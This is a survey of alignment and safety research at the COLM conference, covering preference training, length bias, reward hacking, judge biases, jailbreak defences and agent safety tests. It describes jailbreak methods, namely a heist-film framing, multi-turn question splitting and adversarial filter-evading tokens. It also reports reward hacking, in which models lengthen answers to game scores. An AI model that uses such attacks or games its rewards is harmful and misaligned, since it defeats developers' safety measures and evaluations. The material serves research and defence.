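# Alignment, safety and interpretability research at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), 2024 and 2025

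## The conference, its awards and the basic ideas

The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) is a yearly academic meeting about language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It first met in Philadelphia in October 2024. Researchers already had large conferences for machine learning and for language processing, but the founders argued that general-purpose language models raise questions those conferences don't usually focus on. COLM's statement of purpose calls for a community devoted to "understanding, improving, and critiquing" the technology. That purpose is broad enough to include alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside them. People working in industry helped lead the conference from the start. Of the two general chairs in 2024, Denny Zhou worked at Google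 DeepMind, and Yejin Choi held posts at the University of Washington and the chip maker NVIDIA.

Papers go through OpenReview, a website that runs peer review and can publish the results. Authors submit in late March, reviewers comment and score, and authors get a chance to reply. In COLM's *Call for Papers* for 2026, the reply period runs from 22 May to 8 June and decisions are due on 8 July. Area chairs oversee the reviewers, and programme chairs oversee the area chairs. Roman Klinger, a professor at Bamberg, writes in *Conference Report* (2026) that this is one layer fewer than at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, though he hardly noticed the difference as a reviewer and author. Only accepted papers seem to have public ratings. Paper Copilot's *COLM 2024 Venue Overview*, a page of statistics drawn from OpenReview, shows ratings for 299 papers, the same number that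 were accepted.

| Year | Place | Dates | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Philadelphia | 7–9 October | 1,036 | 299 |
| 2025 | Montreal | 7–10 October | about 1,950 (estimate) | 418 |
| 2026 | San Francisco | 6–9 October | 2,939 | 856 |

The acceptance rate was 29% in both 2024 and 2026. The 2025 rate is less certain because the number of submissions is unclear. Paper Copilot's *COLM 2025 Venue Overview* lists 418 submissions and 418 acceptances, so it must have used the number of accepted papers for both. In a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, accepted papers have submission numbers as high as about 1,950, which is a better indication of the total. If all those numbers belong to full papers, the 2025 rate was roughly 21%, the lowest of the three years. But some may belong to abstracts that never became full papers, in which case the true rate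 was closer to 29%.

COLM has a single track, so talks in the main programme never overlap. Klinger reports that each of the three main days in 2026 had a morning and an afternoon slot, each with a keynote or panel, then four spotlight talks, then posters. That makes 24 spotlights, the same number as in 2025, when about one in seventeen accepted papers got one. The other papers are presented only as posters. Since 2025, the conference has also had an extra day for workshops.

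Acceptance at COLM means that a paper was selected, but the conference is seldom where it first appears. Most authors post their papers on arXiv, a free public archive, months earlier. *Mamba*, one of the best-known papers of the 2024 meeting, was on arXiv in December 2023, ten months before it was presented in Philadelphia. Even the submission deadline came later, on 29 March 2024, according to ServiceNow's *Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), 2024*. Because of this lag, a result from the October 2025 meeting usually concerns models that were available in March of that year, which are now several generations old.

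### The outstanding papers

COLM gives a few papers an outstanding paper award. One of the 2024 winners was *Dated Data*, by Cheng, Marone and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Developers usually announce a cutoff date for a model, the date when they stopped gathering its training text. Cheng and colleagues tested those dates without access to the training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 popular Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured the probability each model assigned to each version. The month whose versions received the highest probability indicates what they call the model's effective cutoff, which was often far from the announced one.

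Jennifer Hu of Harvard's Kempner Institute also lists the award in her CV. The only COLM paper listed there is *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024), which she wrote with the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank. The paper takes a concern from child psychology, that a test can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

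*Mamba* appears to have won an outstanding paper award at COLM 2024. Tri Dao's *Awards* page lists a COLM outstanding paper for that year without naming it, and *Mamba* is the only 2024 COLM paper in Dao's *Publications*. Gu and Dao (2023), then at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, proposed Mamba as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer compares each word with all the words before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba carries forward a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. A relatively small Mamba produced text five times as fast as a similar-sized transformer, according to *A Transformer Alternative Emerges*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI. Gu, Dao and others continued this work with *Mamba-3* in 2026.

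A fourth paper may also have won an award, but this is unconfirmed. In *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023) looked for the point where a text begun by a person switches to machine writing. The group came from Russian, British, French and Japanese institutions.

COLM named four outstanding papers in 2025:

- *Don't Lie to Your Friends*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, has models work together in training so that they learn what they do and don't know.
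- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, by Andrew Lee and colleagues at Harvard, compares the number-lists that different models use to represent words. The part that Megagon Labs' *COLM 2025 Highlights & Research Direction* picked out was a way to carry a steering vector, an addition to a model's internal numbers that shifts its behaviour, from one model to another.
- *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* has twelve authors in the programme that Mila (2025), the Montreal AI institute, drew up. Ben Lipkin of MIT comes first. The paper deals with output that must obey a rule, such as computer code that has to be valid. The usual method checks every possible next word against the rule, and theirs gets by with far fewer checks.
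- *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Stephanie Fu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that models which handle both images and text do much worse on visual tasks, such as judging depth, than a direct readout of their own image-processing component.

Of the confirmed winners, only *Don't Lie to Your Friends*, on honesty, and the Harvard paper, on interpretability, are directly about alignment. Hu and Frank's paper is indirectly relevant, because anyone who tests a model for an ability needs to know when the test itself is hiding it. *Dated Data* also has some relevance to honesty, since a user who trusts an announced cutoff may take stale information for current. *Mamba* and *Fast Controlled Generation* are about efficiency, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* is mostly about vision. No confirmed award in either year went to work on jailbreaks or reward models, which make up a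 good deal of safety research.

### Who publishes safety work at COLM

Safety is a minority interest at the conference. Among the 299 papers of 2024, Paper Copilot counted 12 with the keyword "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on human judgements) and 8 with "interpretability". Authors choose their own keywords, so the number of papers on these topics is surely higher. By 2025 neither term was among the eight most frequent keywords, which included both "Reasoning" and "reasoning" as separate entries.

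Google had the most affiliation entries in both years, with 96 in 2024 and 126 in 2025. The University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit laboratory in Seattle), Meta and Stanford followed in 2025. These totals cover every subject, and the safety papers come more from universities than the totals suggest. At the 2024 meeting, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed how much of RLHF's effect is to make answers longer, and a Harvard group presented a defence, with a mathematical guarantee, against harmful prompts. Researchers at Northeastern University and MIT studied how models represent truth, and researchers at the University of Amsterdam and the Technion in Israel studied whether small sub-networks really explain a model's behaviour.

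COLM is also heavily American. According to Klinger, 62% of its 2026 authors are from the United States and 10% from China, compared with 19% and 50% at ACL's 2025 meeting in Vienna. He attributes the difference largely to travel and visas. With so few authors from China, COLM is a poor sample of what Chinese laboratories are doing.

Safety has been more prominent in the invited talks than in the keyword counts. The 2025 keynote speakers included Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, a security researcher known for breaking machine-learning systems, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, a scholar of law and economics who studies how societies make and enforce rules. The workshop day that year had a session on when people should rely on language models and who is responsible for the results. Researchers from six American universities organised it under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research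 agency, according to the agency's *Conference on Language Modeling Workshop*.

### The basic ideas

**Language model.** In the statistical sense, a language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does this on a small scale. Given "The capital of Illinois is", a model computes a probability for every token it knows, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Suppose "Springfield" gets 0.8 and "Chicago" 0.1. The program draws a token in those proportions, or just takes the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. A long answer is this step repeated hundreds of times, and the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

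P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model gets its probabilities from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model assigns high probability to real text. Klinger points out that ChatGPT and Gemini are products with a language model as one part, not language models in this strict sense.

**Activations.** A language model turns incoming text into output probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. An activation is one of the intermediate numbers, or a list (vector) of them. Activations are like the subtotals in a spreadsheet, which explain the total. They change with every input, while the weights, like the spreadsheet's formulas, stay the same. Researchers who have a copy of the model can record activations, and can also alter them to see what happens to the output.

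**Preference data and reward models.** Predicting text does not by itself make a model helpful, and "helpful" is hard to define as a rule. Developers therefore ask people to compare replies. For example, someone reads two replies about getting red wine out of a tablecloth and picks the better one, and developers add both replies and the choice to the preference data. *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), from CNTR, a technology-responsibility centre at Brown University, is a researcher's reflection on the Montreal meeting. The researcher, who studies how people write specifications for AI systems, observed "to my chagrin" that they increasingly do so through learning from preferences.

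A reward model is a model trained on such comparisons to score how good a response is. The usual recipe turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If the first tablecloth reply scores 2 and the second 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions match the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. The scores reflect whatever influenced people's choices, including things they would not defend if asked.

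A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to give a response its safety training was meant to prevent. For example, a model that declines to explain how to hot-wire a car might do so if asked to write the explanation as dialogue for a heist film. Another method, *Jigsaw Puzzles*, in Hugging Face's list of 2025 COLM papers, splits a harmful question into pieces and gives them to the model over several turns of conversation.

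A **hallucination** is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as "The capital of Illinois is Chicago." In an interview with the Kempner Institute, Hu uses this example to describe how people answer questions. Chicago comes to mind first because it is the biggest and best-known city, and people have to suppress it to give the right answer. She and her collaborators have tested language models on questions of the same kind. A true statement can also be a hallucination if it is unsupported, as when a model with no way to look up a shop's opening hours states them as fact and happens to be right.

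A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Similarly, someone with electricity readings from fifty days when a house was occupied and fifty when it was empty could find a cutoff that separates the two, then use it to guess from a new reading whether anyone is home. To build a probe for truth, researchers run a model on many statements they know to be true or false and record the activations. They then fit a set of weights w and an offset b so that w·a + b is positive for the activations a of true statements and negative for those of false ones. Finally, they test the probe on statements that were not used to train it. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

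## Learning from human preferences and the problem of length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write replies that a reward model scores highly, within limits. The limits matter because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from, and a language model that chases high scores soon writes text that is not. RLHF therefore maximises a reward minus a penalty:

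E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply and r is the reward model's score. The model being trained is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. E[…] is the average over many prompts and the replies that π generates to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same replies, and it is zero when the models are identical. The number β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty for that reply is 0.23 points of reward.

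The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected. This takes a lot of compute because it uses several models at once and the model has to keep generating text throughout training.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the generating. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

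π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the starting probability of each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run the other way, giving the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

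The formula for human choices in the previous section depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities of a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Partway through training with β = 0.1, a pair might have a log-probability ratio of +2 for the preferred reply and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely to write the preferred reply as it was at the start, and a little over a third as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, so σ(0.3) is about 0.574 and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554. The model has improved on this pair, since the loss was 0.693 before training, when both ratios were zero.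 The pair also has less influence on training than it did at the start, because DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a follow-up, *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can also be interpreted token by token, with each token's log-probability ratio indicating how much that token contributed to the reward.

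### How much of the gain is length

Neither method can be better than the preferences it learns from, and people tend to prefer longer answers. Researchers had noticed that RLHF makes replies longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's improvement comes from the added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and automatically generated conversations (RLCD).

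To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped replies by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. A gain within a bin can't come from a shift to longer replies. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close a reply came to a target length. The win rates below are the share of comparisons in which simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

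| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is probably too low. Replies from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so there were few to compare within each bin, and a run with a larger KL penalty gave 15%. The Stack figure may be too high, since those replies were already near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

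The last column is more damaging, because it shows that a reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. A preference for long replies among the simulated annotators can't fully explain this. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight replies and kept the longest. That reply won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although replies chosen this way were longer on average than those of the length-trained model. They suspect that the KL penalty makes the difference, because repetitive padding would take the model far from its starting point and so incur a larger penalty than adding detail. Without the penalty, the length-trained model won just 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

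The preference data favour longer replies less strongly than these results might suggest. The longer reply was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified this bias. They never became confident either way on most training pairs, and where they did, they mostly favoured the longer reply. Balancing the data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. It worked well on Stack, where replies became shorter than the starting model's and annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD the reward model still favoured length. On WebGPT its accuracy fell to 53%, barely above chance, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length.

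### Ensembles of reward models

Gaining reward through length is one case of reward hacking, or scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. A natural remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then made five reward models from each copy, which gave them 25 at each size.

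On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. They disagreed once a language model had been optimised against one of them, and disagreed most when they came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five that each came from a different run. In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of a Reddit post, and a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best. A larger reward model then compared the pick with an ordinary summary. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

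Ensembles help, but even the more varied kind let some errors through. In a chat task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, but after RLHF against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's replies were. Models trained for summary quality came to write summaries twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Models trained for factual accuracy came to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error.

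Averaging an ensemble of reward models can't remove an error that every member makes. Each reward model had learned the same weak association, such as one between lists and helpfulness, and extended it to replies unlike any in the data. Disagreement within an ensemble is a good warning sign for close calls between familiar replies, but a poor one far from the training data, where all the members can be confidently wrong in the same way. RLHF pushes the language model toward these unfamiliar replies.

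### Taking length out of the verdict

Automatic judges have a similar bias. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a developer could inflate this rate. They ran the baseline, a version of GPT-4, against itself with different prompts. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

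Their correction is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers m to b) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

The first term is the general difference in quality between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long.

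With the correction, the same GPT-4 model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models to compare, this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The models that fell most in the ranking were open ones trained with RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

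A developer could exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to shortness. In a test, this trick raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure. The regression also treats the whole effect of length as bias, but someone who asks for a detailed itinerary may be right to prefer the longer one.

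### When dividing by length backfires

By early 2025 much of the interest had moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This rule doesn't become less accurate as the model drifts, so developers often drop the KL penalty. The rule also doesn't favor long answers. Yet the answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the best-known model of this kind, kept getting longer in training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect.

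Part of the cause may have been the arithmetic of the training algorithm. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, examined group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, the advantage, is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. GRPO then divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer.

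Suppose a group has two right answers, each with a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, each with a reward of 0. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens, each of its tokens gets a penalty of 0.01. If the other has 1,000 tokens, each gets a penalty of 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, training reinforces short ones more strongly.

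Liu and colleagues propose removing both divisions, and call the result Dr. GRPO. Every token in both wrong answers then gets the same penalty, 0.5 in this example, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the answer. Removing the division by the standard deviation also stops the algorithm from giving extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even as the gains in reward slowed. With Dr. GRPO, the growth levelled off, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Some growth remained, so the bias explains only part of the lengthening. Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide by length, although PPO's formula does not.

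Dividing by length may cause a different problem in preference training. Some successors to DPO, such as SimPO, drop the reference model and compare the model's own log-probabilities for the two replies. A long reply has a lower total, because every token adds another negative number, so these methods use the average per token. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Science on COLM's 2025 list, argues that averaging gives the model a shortcut. Later tokens in a coherent text tend to be easier to predict, so a longer text usually has a higher average. Training is supposed to lower the average of rejected replies, and a model can do this by learning to end them early, without learning what was wrong with them.

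REFA penalizes the probability of the end-of-text token, and the penalty grows with the gap in length between a reply and the longest reply to the same prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a fixed set of preferences, the best variant of REFA had a win rate of 26.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 22.0% for SimPO. In another experiment, an instruction-tuned Llama model reached 52.2% after three rounds of training on its own newly generated replies.

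The evidence for the shortcut is weaker than these scores suggest. It rests on the premise that average uncertainty falls with length, which Gupta and colleagues present as a conjecture supported by measurements on two models. The penalty also makes replies longer, and judges favor longer replies anyway. Between the first and third rounds, the ordinary win rate rose by about 22 points and the length-controlled one by about 15, so some of the apparent progress was probably due to length.

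### Reasoning models as judges

A model judge that is biased by length and other surface features might do better if it reasons before deciding. Wang, Lou and colleagues (COLM 2025) tested this for four biases, not including length, in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, with three non-reasoning models. In the bandwagon test, which added a false statement that most people favoured the wrong answer, R1's accuracy on one set of preference pairs fell from 73% to 37%.

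Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not protect models against such pressure, but their results are slightly more favorable to reasoning than that. Averaged over the four preference datasets, R1 lost 20.5 points, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model from the same family, lost 32.5. But GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason in this way, lost only about 7, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned. R1 lost much less on factual questions, about 2 points on average.

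Reasoning also seems to bring a new weakness, as R1 favoured whichever answer came second. On one dataset, it was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. Wang and colleagues guessed that it was treating the earlier text as a draft and the later text as the conclusion. When they put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, the bias grew stronger. V3 showed a similar pattern, so the cause may lie in DeepSeek's training data.

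*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judging with and without a reasoning step on 1,000 examples. The judge was more consistent with reasoning on every bias tested, including verbosity. Verbosity was a particular weak point without reasoning, with verdicts staying the same only about 74% of the time.

### Post-training in 2026

Post-training, which follows the initial stage of text prediction, still appears to use both kinds of reward. Developers do not need a reward model when a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. No such rule exists for advice, essays and summaries, so developers still rely on human preferences or a model that approximates them.

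The GRPO bias is the easiest of the problems above to fix, since the correction deletes two terms from a formula. Reward hacking is much harder. *UMM-RM* (December 2025) still treats it as unsolved and proposes building a reward model from several specialised parts and then merging them. It also describes ensembles that use less compute because several small scoring components share one large network. The components therefore share the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such ensembles less robust than those whose members were pretrained separately.

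The sizes of these effects, including the 2% and 90% figures, are out of date for current systems. Singhal and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the reward models in the Google ensembles had at most 3 billion parameters. The underlying problem doesn't depend on model size in the same way. If people choose the longer answer somewhat more often than its content deserves, a larger reward model trained on those choices can learn that preference too.

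## Resistance to attack and the design of tests

Developers also use training on preferences to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and the results are just as imperfect. *Jigsaw Puzzles*, a multi-turn attack that Yang and colleagues presented at COLM in 2025, succeeded 93.76% of the time on average against five models from 2024. Developers can also put a separate classifier in front of the model to block harmful prompts, but attackers can target this filter too. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained a small filter that caught every harmful prompt in their test set, but it caught none after they added 20 tokens chosen to mislead it.

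### A defence with a proof

Kumar and colleagues, at Harvard and the University of Maryland, noticed that this kind of attack adds text to a harmful request but leaves the request itself intact. Their defence, erase-and-check, looks for the original request underneath. Against text added at the end, it works as follows:

1. Run the safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat with the last two tokens deleted, then the last three, up to a chosen limit d.
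3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version. Accept it only if every version passes.

Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20. The version with 15 tokens deleted is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check must reject the attacked prompt, whatever the 15 tokens were. This makes it a certified defence, because for any set of harmful requests and any added ending of up to d tokens:

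share of attacked prompts rejected ≥ share of original requests that the filter flags

Kumar and colleagues could therefore measure the guaranteed detection rate of two filters without running any attacks. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing. With a sample of that size, its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%.

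The cost depends on where the added tokens may be. These are the numbers of checks for a prompt that is 30 tokens long, including whatever the attacker added:

| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 4,526 |

The last figure is the number of ways to delete up to three of 30 tokens (1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060). With the DistilBERT filter, guarding against two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and guarding against six took 28 seconds, longer than most people would wait for a chatbot to start answering.

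More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would produce a false alarm on about 2% of safe prompts, and 4,526 checks on about 99%. The real errors are far from independent, because the shortened versions of a prompt are much alike. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of safe prompts. With added endings of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. With up to six scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version wrongly rejected one of 120 safe prompts. ChatGPT wrote these safe prompts, and those from real users are probably less predictable. Even a 2% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a service where nearly all prompts are harmless.

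The method needs less computation without the guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts, they still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, taking under 0.03 seconds for each.

The certified guarantee also covers only added text, up to the stated length, so an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request or spreading it over several turns. With Llama 2, the filter missed 8% of requests even in their plain form, and the guarantee doesn't help with these.

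More recent defences offer no proof but try to cover more kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) screens prompts and replies with trained filters. In Anthropic's automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. That is far better than the unprotected models of 2024, but the tests covered only particular attacks, and a determined attacker will try others. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

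### Harmless data that weakens safety training

A model can also lose its safety training with no attacker involved. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further on their own examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested the effect of this on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. Before fine-tuning, the model gave fully harmful answers to none of 520 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, it did so 13% of the time. This rose to 35% with the whole of Alpaca, even though the researchers had used a keyword search to remove anything openly harmful.

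To find out which examples make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, the researchers scored each one by the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. An example scored higher if that direction was similar to the one produced by training on answers to harmful requests, and lower if it was similar to the one produced by training on refusals. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 66.5%, about the same as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring examples produced a rate of 3.8%.

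The comparison with refusals was essential. When He and colleagues ranked examples only by their resemblance to harmful data, the bottom 100 did slightly more damage than the top 100. A developer who screens data only for similarity to harmful material could therefore keep the wrong examples.

Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics problems. The format seems to matter, because rewriting the answers in 100 random examples as lists raised the rate of harmful replies from 13% to 55.5%. He and colleagues conjecture that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually starts with something like "I'm sorry", and a model just trained on answers that start with "1." may be less likely to start with an apology.

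Developers who want a model to be good at mathematics can't leave it out of the fine-tuning data. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fine-tuning on 100 random examples led to harmful answers 41% of the time, while fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring examples did so 19% of the time. Accuracy on the problems rose from 18.4% before fine-tuning to 21.0% with the random examples and 19.2% with the low-scoring ones. He et al. consider the two accuracies similar, and the difference is small relative to the variation between runs. But if the difference is real, screening removed most of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning as well as about half of the harmful answers.

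No human reviewer would object to a unit conversion or a list of party games, so developers need to repeat their safety tests after fine-tuning as well as inspect the data. A ranking of examples made with one model can also be used for another, though less reliably. Fine-tuning on examples that scored high with Llama 2, rather than on random ones, raised the rate of harmful answers from 26% to 43% in Llama 3 and from 34% to 49% in Google's Gemma. Audio models have the same problem. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh and Houmansadr point out that a harmless recording can resemble harmful material in how it sounds as well as in its words.

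### Testing agents in a simulated world

Counting harmful answers works as a test for a chatbot, but an agent, a model that can use tools, may do harm without writing anything offensive, for example by prescribing a controlled drug without checking the patient's identity. Because this can't be tested on real patients, *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play everyone except the agent.

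Each test starts from a scenario. In one, smoke is coming from the kitchen of a smart home that the agent manages, and the user wants to convince the agent that there is no fire. One copy of GPT-4o plays the user, with a name, a personality and a goal that the agent can't see, so the agent has to work out the user's intentions. Another copy makes up plausible responses from the tools. The user doesn't see these and has to rely on what the agent reports.

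GPT-4o then judges the whole episode against a checklist of safe outcomes and risky ones, such as calling the fire brigade when nothing is burning, written for that scenario. It also checks for four general kinds of risk: unsafe operation of tools, harmful content, harm to society, and violations of law or rights. An episode counts as risky if GPT-4o finds a problem in any of these five categories, and a model's risk ratio is its share of risky episodes.

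Zhou and colleagues wrote 21 scenarios by hand and had GPT-4o adapt another 111 from existing datasets, then checked and corrected them. With five users per scenario, each model went through 660 episodes. The risk ratios of the 12 main models ranged from 49% to 71%. Larger models usually did better, but stronger reasoning did not guarantee safety. In a separate comparison of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 reasoned better than DeepSeek's R1 but had a higher risk ratio (47% versus 35%).

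Most agents had the most trouble with malicious users when tools were also involved. Well-meaning users often made interactions safer by supplying missing details when the agent asked. A single-prompt test would miss both effects. In scenarios based on two older collections of jailbreaks, GPT-4 Turbo behaved riskily more often over several turns than in a single exchange, up to three times as often for one of the collections. This wasn't true of a third collection, which came out after the model. Zhou and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on the older collections, which would make it look safer on those exact prompts than it was.

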